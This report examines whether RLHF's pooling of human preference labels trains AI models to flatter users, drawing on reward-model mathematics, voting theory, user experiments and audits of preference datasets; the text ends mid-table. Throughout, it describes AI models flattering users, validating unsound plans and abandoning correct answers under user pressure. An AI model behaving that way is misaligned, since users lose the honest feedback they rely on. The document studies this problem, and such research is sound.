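# Differing tastes for disagreement and whether pooling human preferences trains AI models to flatter

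## Preference labels, reward models and the question of flattery

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers from an AI language model, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The method suits questions that have no checkable answer, because most people can say which of two replies they like better even when nobody can write a formula for a good one. Critics say it also teaches models to flatter. People differ in how much they want an assistant to agree with them, and RLHF usually merges their choices into a single score. Does the merging itself favor flattery, or does it only pass on what people chose?

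A user tells an assistant that they will quit their job next month and put their savings into a board-game café, and asks what it thinks. They have never worked in a café, their savings cover five months of rent, and they say their friends are "being negative". The assistant generates three answers. The validating answer praises the user's courage and tells them to ignore the doubters. The neutral answer lists what new café owners usually consider and gives no opinion. The challenging answer says that five months is too short and that the user should keep the job for now. Validation here means affirming a user's view, action or self-image, whether or not the affirmation is deserved. Pushback means correcting, questioning or disagreeing.

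Three raters compare the answers. A rater is anyone whose choice becomes training data. Ruth thinks the café could work, and ranks the validating answer first, the neutral one second and the challenging one last. Omar expects the café to fail and would want to be told so, and he ranks the answers in the reverse order. Jan also expects it to fail but dislikes being lectured by software, and ranks the neutral answer first, the validating one second and the challenging one last.

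### From choices to a trained model

Each time a rater chooses between two answers, the choice is recorded as a preference label. If all three raters compare all three pairs, they produce nine labels. These labels leave out much of what the raters think. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes forms that ask raters for a graded judgment, on five or eight points from "much better" to "much worse", which developers then reduce to a binary signal before training. Omar's strong objection to the praise and Jan's mild preference for the neutral answer therefore produce the same kind of label. Each label also covers only the two answers shown. If Omar had seen only the validating and neutral answers, the data would show that he chose the neutral one, but not that he wanted pushback.

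According to Lambert, professional raters now produce the datasets for the most popular models. Many products also ask ordinary users to choose between two replies or click thumbs up or down. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models.

The second step fits a reward model, which is a model, usually a neural network, that gives each response a numerical score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

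P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. Solving the formula for the score gap gives d = ln(p / (1 − p)), so an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons against another scores higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged.

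The formula can give the same gap of 0.85 for very different groups of people. Every rater might lean mildly toward A and pick it seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten might always pick A while the other three never do.

Developers choose the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. In the café case, the neutral answer wins four of its six comparisons, the validating answer three and the challenging answer two. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those nine labels gives scores of about 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so the challenging answer, which Omar ranked first, gets the lowest score. A real reward model must also score text that no rater has judged, so a pattern it learns from replies about cafés can carry over to replies about essays or quarrels.

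In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers usually penalize the model for straying too far from the base policy, its distribution of responses before this training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) represents this trade-off with a single parameter for optimization pressure. Higher values push the model harder toward high reward and away from the base policy. Training produces one model for all users, which has no record that Omar and Ruth disagreed and will answer both of them from the same distribution.

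### What counts as flattery

The praise in the café case is sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or siding with a user when the facts or good judgment call for correction or challenge. If the same user had ten years of experience running cafés and enough savings to cover two years of rent, the same praise would still be validation, but it might be fair and therefore not sycophantic.

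Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test along these lines with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-description; the response shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny of the premise or needed correction. Agreement or empathy without such a loss does not qualify. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use a narrower standard. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, which avoids mistaking ignorance for flattery. This standard works well for factual questions, such as naming capital cities, but poorly for matters of taste, such as judging cafés, because they have no correct answer to check against.

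Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But when the experts rated 24 specific behaviors, they disagreed so much that the reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks for validation and indirectness in personal advice.

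Tone causes much of the confusion, because a reply can be warm and still disagree. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks whether the assistant likes a poem. The assistant can begin with "I can understand why you like the poem" and go on to either praise it or list its flaws. They tested whether people value a receptive tone, apart from the verdict. Each of 200 participants compared pairs of replies to five posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Both replies told the poster that they were in the wrong, but one had been rewritten to acknowledge the poster's perspective. Participants rated the rewrite 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale when the original was a human comment, but only 0.13 points higher when a model had written the original, perhaps because the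 models' replies were already more receptive than the human ones.

A rater who picks the kinder reply may not want agreement, but tone and substance tend to move together in models. Isley and colleagues used an index that stands at 0.5 when it makes no difference whether the user or a neutral narrator tells the story, and rises when the model judges the user more leniently. A plain instruction to be more receptive moved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model settled its judgment before rewriting the reply, the index rose only to 0.48. Similarly, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that models trained for warmth made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals when users stated a false belief. The gap was 6.8 points on the same questions without the false belief, so some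 of the loss is ordinary inaccuracy. Still, a reward model that learns to score warmth highly could also encourage some unwarranted agreement.

A label also doesn't show why the rater preferred the validating answer. Ruth prefers it because she believes the plan is sound. Jan believes the plan is unsound but still prefers validation to a challenge. Shapira and colleagues distinguish "self-agreement", in which raters favor the response that matches their own belief, from a liking for answers that feel supportive even when the rater does not share the user's view. Ruth differs from Omar in belief and Jan differs from him in taste, so better information about café finances might change Ruth's label but would not change Jan's.

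The distinction matters for how developers collect data. If the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, the rater's belief and the user's belief are the same. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement yields more sycophantic models than independent labeling does, but they have not tested it. Lambert also lists the choice between the two arrangements as an open question in data collection, and notes that independent labeling is hard in a multi-turn conversation, which has to continue in real time while somebody else judges each reply.

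### Reward learning as voting

The reward model combined the three rankings from Ruth, Omar and Jan into one. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision, any procedure that does this is called an aggregation rule. Majority vote is the familiar example. The Borda count ranks each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. Other rules select any option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, called a Condorcet winner. In the café case, the neutral answer is the Condorcet winner and also wins the Borda count.

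Rules do not always agree so neatly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out an electorate of 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs picks B. No option is a Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one meets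 a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on the subject, calls the choice of rule a value judgment.

RLHF also involves that judgment, usually without anyone having debated it. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the standard method assumes a single true reward function and treats differences between raters' choices as random error. On that assumption there is nothing to aggregate, and Omar's dissent is noise. But when raters want different things, fitting one set of scores to all their labels determines how much each person's wishes count. Conitzer and colleagues call this "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) trace the aggregation rule to the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and identify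 the usual loss function with the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training methods that skip the separate reward model as collective decision rules too.

The comparison with voting has limits. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, each prompt goes to one rater, so there are no votes to count on the café. The network instead pools preferences across prompts by fitting one scoring function to labels from different people. The outcome also depends on who judged which pairs. *Aggregation* warns that if developers show raters some kinds of response more often than others, they change the implicit rule.

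### Three separate claims

The charge that pooling trains models to flatter combines three claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The first is that raters on average favor validation. Researchers can test this with preference labels before training a model. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5% of experts agreed with a similar claim, that users prefer sycophantic responses, but this is only informed opinion. In the same survey, 88.7% named RLHF or preference learning as the primary cause of sycophancy, but that doesn't show whether they blame the raters or the way training combines their preferences.

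The second claim is that pooling adds a bias of its own. If another rater who shares Ruth's order replaces Jan, the validating answer gets the top score of 0.47. The reward model now favors flattery, but so do two of the three raters, and a plain majority vote would give the same result. Evidence of a pooling bias must show that the reward model ranks validation higher than some defensible rule for combining the raters' preferences would. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for praise and treats all answers alike, so any such bias has to come from how tastes are spread across raters or from the pairs they happened to see.

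The third claim is that serving each person's taste would be better. Omar would get his challenge and Jan would get the neutral list. But if Ruth is opening the café, a model fitted to her taste will praise the plan, and five months later she may wish it hadn't. What people choose can differ from what they want. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers that the person prefers them, even though the person would rather eat something healthier.

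## How much people differ in wanting agreement or challenge

If everyone wanted the same amount of agreement from an assistant, one model could suit them all, and the rule for combining their choices would hardly matter. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) took a fairly direct measurement of how much people differ by having 500 American adults try three assistants and pick a favorite. This experiment was the last of five studies on AI and personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.

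### A choice among three assistants

Participants described a situation they wanted advice on and discussed it with each of three assistants for three turns. They saw the assistants only as Models A, B and C, in random order. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and formatting. One agreed with users and supported their views. Another stayed neutral and laid out several perspectives. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people even when not asked to, the researchers ran the neutral replies through the model a second time to delete affirming language. The third assistant questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. Afterward, participants named the assistant they would most want to continue talking to.

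Ibrahim and colleagues call the agreeing assistant sycophantic, using the word for any active affirmation of a user's views. Some participants presumably held sensible views, so the experiment measures people's taste for validation, whether or not it is warranted.

Of the 500 participants, 273 (54.6%) chose the validating assistant, and almost half preferred one of the other two. The published chi-square statistic, which grows as the counts move away from an even three-way split, is 103.35. The remaining 227 people must have split 125 to 102 to produce that value. The statistic is the same whichever count belongs to the challenger, so either 25% or 20.4% of participants wanted to continue with the assistant that argued against them.

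Careless clicking is unlikely to explain that minority, because its members gave different reasons for their choice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely than those who chose the validating one to say that it gave the most objective advice. People who chose the validating assistant were more likely than either other group to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to.

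The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people preferred the sycophantic assistant because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the result supports, since each group may have believed that its own favorite gave the best advice.

Trying the assistants side by side may also have helped people notice the difference. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues (summarized in Stanford University, 2026), participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective.

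### Ratings of a single assistant

Most people ask one assistant for advice and decide whether they like it, without comparing several. Hall and Hart published an experiment that worked this way in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes it for Korean readers in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem of their own and discussed it with one chatbot. Some got a chatbot that validated their thinking, some got one that challenged it, and the rest got a popular model in its default state.

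People who talked with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and also points out that Hall and Hart did not test whether anybody made a better decision afterward.

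A developer who asked these participants how much they had enjoyed themselves would therefore conclude that users want validation, while one who asked how much they had learned would conclude that users want a challenge.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the behavior of four assistants, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and then asked people to use them. They told the "objective" assistant to put accuracy before agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. The default assistant had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic assistant looked for reasons the user might be right and disagreed only gently, while the strongly sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy.

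In the first of two user studies, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals with one assistant, then rated it on five-point scales. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. The table sets those ratings beside the results of automated tests. Validation is the share of replies that affirmed the user, across a large set of advice requests and personal statements. Accuracy is the share of factual questions that the assistant still answered correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer. The last two columns show how many points higher each of the other assistants scored than the objective assistant, after statistical adjustment.

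| Assistant | Validation | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 78.4% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94.3% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94.3% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also trusted it less than the default one (3.73 points versus 4.26). All four assistants were about equally accurate on neutral factual questions where no user pushed for an answer, so the instructions had changed how the model handled disagreement rather than its factual knowledge.

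Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy-approval gap. They caution that it does not mean participants knowingly preferred wrong answers. Their design could not test this, because they measured accuracy with factual quizzes but took the ratings from policy debates, which have no answer key.

People seem to want some validation from an assistant, but to care little for more than a standard model already gives. The strongly sycophantic assistant gave way on almost every factual question, but with about 50 people per assistant, the study did not detect that users rated it any higher than the default model. Hall and Hart likewise found that a default chatbot pleased people about as much as one built to validate them. In the three-way choice, however, the validating assistant easily beat a neutral one from which the researchers had removed the usual affirmation.

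### Dislike of disagreement or dislike of its tone

Some of the apparent dislike of challenge may be dislike of how models deliver it. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and warmth separately, and say they cannot tell which of the two lowered the objective assistant's ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone, which makes this explanation less likely for their result. Still, deleting affirming phrases from a reply probably makes it sound less warm as well as more neutral.

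People can become more open to disagreement when their opponent listens. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 participants chatted live with bots that argued against their most polarized political views. Some bots listened actively and acknowledged what the participant had said, while others did this much less. Participants who talked with the receptive bots became more willing to talk again with someone who disagreed with them, whether a person or an AI. They also showed more intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong.

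All of these bots disagreed with the user, so the experiments do not show that people like a receptive opponent as much as an ally. They do suggest that how many people tolerate pushback depends on how it is worded. A rater who rejects a blunt correction might have accepted a better-worded one, in which case counting rejected corrections would overstate how many people want agreement.

### What people say they want

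When people haven't been shown a reply, they rate emotional support and validation as less important from an AI than from someone close to them. In the first of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important several kinds of support would be, with each person randomly assigned to rate support from either someone close to them or an AI system. Participants rated emotional support 0.77 standard deviations more important from a person than from an AI. The gap was 0.64 for esteem support, which means validation and recognition of one's strengths, and 0.29 for certainty about what to do next. There was no significant difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

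People say that validation should come mainly from friends and family, but the validating assistant was also good at providing it. In a follow-up study, 391 people discussed a real situation with either the validating or the neutral assistant. Those who used the validating assistant rated it 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support and 0.54 higher on emotional support, but no better on information.

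In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied the stated wishes of a much more varied group. They analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to write a few sentences telling an AI how it should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and each other value came up in less than a quarter.

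Among the people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. A reply that defers to expert consensus would satisfy the second group but might annoy the third. Respondents also disagreed about whether a model should behave like a human.

The 49% surely leaves out many people who would have said yes if asked whether an AI should tell the truth. The answers averaged 40 words and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note, reflect whatever was at the top of people's minds. Sorting free text into values also takes some judgment. When two people coded the same sample, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

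Half of one group asked for truth, and more than half of another chose validation. Both results can be right, because an assistant can validate someone without saying anything false, for example by telling them that their anger at a brother is understandable. The 228 people in the first study said that validation mattered less from an AI than from a friend, but it might still matter a good deal to them.

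What people want from an assistant in general can also differ from what they want in a particular conversation. Someone can sincerely want an honest assistant and still, on a bad evening, choose the reply that takes their side. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to ask people what they want and then record what the same people choose. Ibrahim and colleagues used separate participants for the two questions, so their results cannot show how many individuals depart from their own stated wishes.

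### Tastes that change with the situation

The same person may want harsh criticism of a job application and kind words after a funeral. Respondents to the PRISM survey often drew such distinctions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that they separated what an AI should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested". The survey had invited them to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, which probably encouraged such answers. Even so, raters who compare two replies have no way to record that they want something only when they ask for it.

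Lee makes a similar point about mood. Not every conversation is meant for learning, and a chatbot that opens with a rebuttal on someone's worst day could be both accurate and cruel. Wanting comfort that day is weak evidence of what the person would want a week later.

Experiments have not yet tracked such changes within individuals. In the three-way choice, preferences did not differ significantly between topics. But the test's published details imply 11 topics, or about 45 people per topic on average, and every topic was a matter of personal advice. Each participant also brought only one situation, so the test compares different people with different problems. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed three topics, but always with the same assistant.

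The 54.6% could mean two things. People may have stable preferences, in which case all participants would make the same choice if they repeated the experiment. Or everyone may have the same changeable taste and choose validation a little more than half the time. In that case only about 40% would repeat their choice, which is the rate at which two independent draws from the observed shares match. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and one choice per person is not enough to determine where.

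The average appeal of validation lasts longer than one conversation. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a validating, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about everyday problems. Throughout, people with the validating assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people with the neutral or challenging one. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. If novelty alone had explained that feeling, it would have declined.

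### Gender, age and culture

Little is known about whether women, older people or members of particular cultures want more agreement from AI than others do. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women for the three-way choice, but they did not plan to analyse the results by gender, only by how people ranked the assistants, the order in which they tried them and the reasons they gave.

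An experiment with 250 women and 250 men, and overall shares like those above, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how much they like flattery only if the gap were at least about 12 percentage points. It would usually miss a real difference of five points. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample, the gap would have to be nearly 30 points, so experiments of this size can reveal very little about small minorities. Interviews with LGBTQ+ users could show how much someone who expects rejection at home values an affirming reply, but not how common that taste is.

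Higher ratings of flattering assistants from women would not show that women like flattery more than men do either, because women might rate all assistants higher. A better test is to compare men and women on the gap between each person's ratings of validating and challenging replies.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues report that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models even after the analysis controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI. The preference is therefore not a side effect of who happened to take part. But these controls don't measure how much people differ, because they estimate one average preference for the whole sample. The result would be the same if young people liked flattery twice as much as old people.

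Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research that links being male, younger and more educated with more positive views of AI and more trust in it. These general attitudes don't show who wants an assistant to agree with them. A young, educated enthusiast might use an assistant mainly to find flaws in an argument, while someone who distrusts AI might reject both its praise and its criticism.

There is even less evidence on culture. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI. In one they cite, the Global AI Dialogues, people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerian participants meant that its output should be good, while Japanese and German participants meant that it should adapt to the student. It is therefore risky to assume that raters everywhere mean the same thing by a word like "supportive".

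Participants in the three-way choice experiment and in Naveed and Fain's studies all lived in the United States. Norms about giving and seeking support vary between societies, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the effects they found could differ in size or even direction elsewhere. The 54.6% figure comes from American adults who take paid online surveys, and the choice experiment has not yet been repeated in other countries.

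### Personality, friends and who gets hurt

The three-week study found no support for the idea that flattery appeals most to agreeable people or to lonely ones. Agreeableness, the strength of a person's social network and prior trust in AI advice made no significant difference to any of its four main outcomes.

One of those outcomes, how inclined people were to take personal problems to their AI instead of to friends and family, comes close to a measure of taste. Compared with the neutral assistant, the validating one narrowed the gap between AI and friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People with few social ties did not shift significantly more than people with many. The follow-up study of support likewise found no difference between frequent and infrequent AI users in how they rated the validating assistant.

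These null results are evidence against the idea that a vulnerable few create the demand for flattery, but they do not rule out moderate differences between people. The 0.37-point effect is only 0.19 standard deviations. If researchers split the participants into a more agreeable half and a less agreeable half, they could expect to detect a difference in the effect only if it were larger than roughly 0.4 standard deviations. They would probably find no difference even if one half responded considerably more than the other.

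A trait that predicts who enjoys validation does not necessarily predict who is harmed by it. Two people might share Ruth's plan to open a café and her confidence in it. Both prefer the validating answer and give it the same preference label. One has a sister who runs a restaurant and goes through the figures with her that weekend. The other has nobody to ask, so she is far more likely to lose her savings.

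Ibrahim and colleagues suggest more generally that friends and relatives can supply the honest perspective that a sycophantic assistant leaves out. Their data only partly test this. After three weeks, people with the validating assistant were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Social satisfaction was not one of the four main outcomes, so the null result for social ties leaves open whether isolated people lost more satisfaction.

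Another of their experiments suggests, tentatively, that what predicts how much people like an assistant may not predict how much it harms them. In that experiment, 592 participants talked with either the validating or the neutral assistant. Those who talked with the validating one expected to need more effort to make a confidant understand the same problem, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. The effect was somewhat stronger when the confidant was a friend or family member than when it was a romantic partner. In the study of support, however, the type of confidant did not significantly affect how people rated the assistant. The difference is small and comes from separate samples, so it needs further study before it can be treated as a finding.

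Ratings are also a poor guide to harm when comparing assistants. In Naveed and Fain's policy debates, people changed their stated opinion about equally often with each assistant, in roughly 37% of discussions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the default one, although the overall difference among the four assistants was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. A fall in confidence helps someone who was too sure but harms someone who was right.

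In their second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with an assistant's feedback. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for those with the mildly sycophantic one. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors, which bad advice can't harm much, so the results could differ for a business plan.

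## What raters' choices reward in existing preference datasets

People who try out assistants in an experiment choose for themselves, while the raters who produce training data are often paid and may be judging replies to requests they would never have made. Their choices might favor agreement more or less than the experiments suggest. Several public datasets include both the replies raters chose and those they rejected, so researchers can compare the two.

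### The first evidence from labels

By 2021, researchers suspected that training on human judgments would produce models that tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the evidence that later work usually cites in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers hired by the AI company Anthropic picked the more helpful of two replies. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs.

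To estimate how much each feature counted, they used the Bradley-Terry formula and split the score gap d into named parts:

d = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃.

Each f is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each w is a weight estimated from the labels. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted roughly 72%, so the 23 features seem to cover most of what makes these choices predictable.

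Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was always among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances. All the effects were small, with a single feature changing a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. A reply that matched the user's view would therefore beat an otherwise equal one perhaps 56% of the time. The statistical method pulls every weight toward zero, so these estimates are slightly conservative.

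The same researchers also tested whether people prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief or one that corrects it. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to a user who stated each one. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The false replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 drafts of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

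Sharma and colleagues suggest that combining the judgments of more people could reduce sycophancy, contrary to the claim that pooling trains models to flatter. Taking a majority vote would help when most raters can spot the error. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correction, a majority will choose it 68% of the time. But if the misconception fools most people and each rater has only a 40% chance, a majority will choose the correction just 32% of the time.

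Raters may also be penalizing corrections for their brevity. Anthropic's reward model for training Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Brevity probably accounts for much of the bare correction's disadvantage.

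Even if preference labels are biased toward flattery, they may not be the main reason a model flatters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from preference labels. Preference training, the last stage, raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons.

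### Comforting words in advice datasets

HH-RLHF consists mostly of factual exchanges, but many users ask for personal advice, where there is often no correct answer for a rater to recognize. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the image people want to have of themselves. A model can protect it by affirming the user or avoiding any challenge. The researchers applied their measures to four preference datasets and concluded that the datasets reward this behavior. Researchers at Meta later reported that the differences between preferred and rejected replies were statistically significant in all four datasets but small.

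*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows which kinds of flattery raters favored. It covers 1,404 requests for personal advice, 946 of them from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback, which uses AI feedback. GPT-4o marked whether each reply offered emotional validation, used hedged and indirect language, suggested only ways of coping that would leave the situation unchanged, or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

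Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and indirect language, which Cheng and colleagues classify as expression. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to avoid recommending real action, which the researchers classify as content. This suggests that raters rewarded a gentler tone but not worse advice.

The result for framing is weaker than it looks. In the same study, models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to a separate set of advice questions. If models accept it as often in the preference data, both replies in most pairs will accept it, and the rater can't choose one that challenges it.

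### Sixty thousand comparisons

Agreement can be the right response, so a dataset in which raters prefer it does not necessarily reward flattery. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish justified agreement from flattery. The study includes the most detailed audit of human labels so far, as well as experiments on AI judges and user profiles.

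They used an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It first identifies the claims a user makes and judges whether each one is valid. The possible labels include valid, partially valid, unsupported and invalid, with others for contested questions, matters of faith or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can check. The grader then places the reply on a seven-step scale:

| Score | Type of reply |
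|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omission of a relevant concern |
| 5 | Implicit validation |
| 6 | Explicit validation |

The validating answer to the café plan would score 6, and the challenging answer 0 or 1. The neutral list would score 3, or 4 if the grader thought it should have mentioned that the savings cover only five months of rent.

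Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (an open platform where users vote between replies from two models) and Community Alignment (in which people from five countries choose among four replies). They turned each four-way choice into three pairs by matching the chosen reply with each of the others. The three datasets yielded 63,710 comparisons in all.

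Their main measure is a margin, the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Tie | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable reply wins, ties aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
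| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Raters favored the more agreeable reply in all three datasets, though only barely in Community Alignment. A win rate of 59% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.36, and 52% to about 0.1. The 59% for HH-RLHF is slightly higher than the 56% implied by the analysis of Sharma and colleagues, who held other features of the replies constant. The Meta researchers did not control for these features, so some of their 59% may reflect qualities that accompany agreement, such as fluency or thoroughness.

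The grader is reasonably good at recognizing unwarranted agreement. It matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 test items. In all 24 errors, it found unwarranted agreement where most of the humans did not. It is less reliable at judging which of two replies is more validating. When the researchers repeated the work with two other models as graders, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs. Random errors of this kind push a margin toward zero, so the true preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the margins in the table. All three graders found a positive margin in every dataset, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

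### Right and wrong claims

The grader also marked whether each reply agreed when it should have objected, or objected when it should have agreed. In 19.7% of Chatbot Arena pairs, exactly one reply contained unwarranted agreement. Raters chose that reply 55% of the time, compared with 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment.

Unwarranted pushback was rarer, but raters disliked it more consistently. When exactly one reply in a pair wrongly challenged the user, raters rejected that reply 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 61% in Community Alignment and 59% in HH-RLHF. Objecting to a mistaken correction is not the same as wanting flattery, but a reward model trained on these choices could still learn to score corrections lower even when the user is wrong.

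Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about valid claims. A dataset full of users who are right will reward agreement for good reasons, and may still teach a model a general association between agreement and reward. They broke the margins down by validity and subject to see where the preference was strongest:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
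| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
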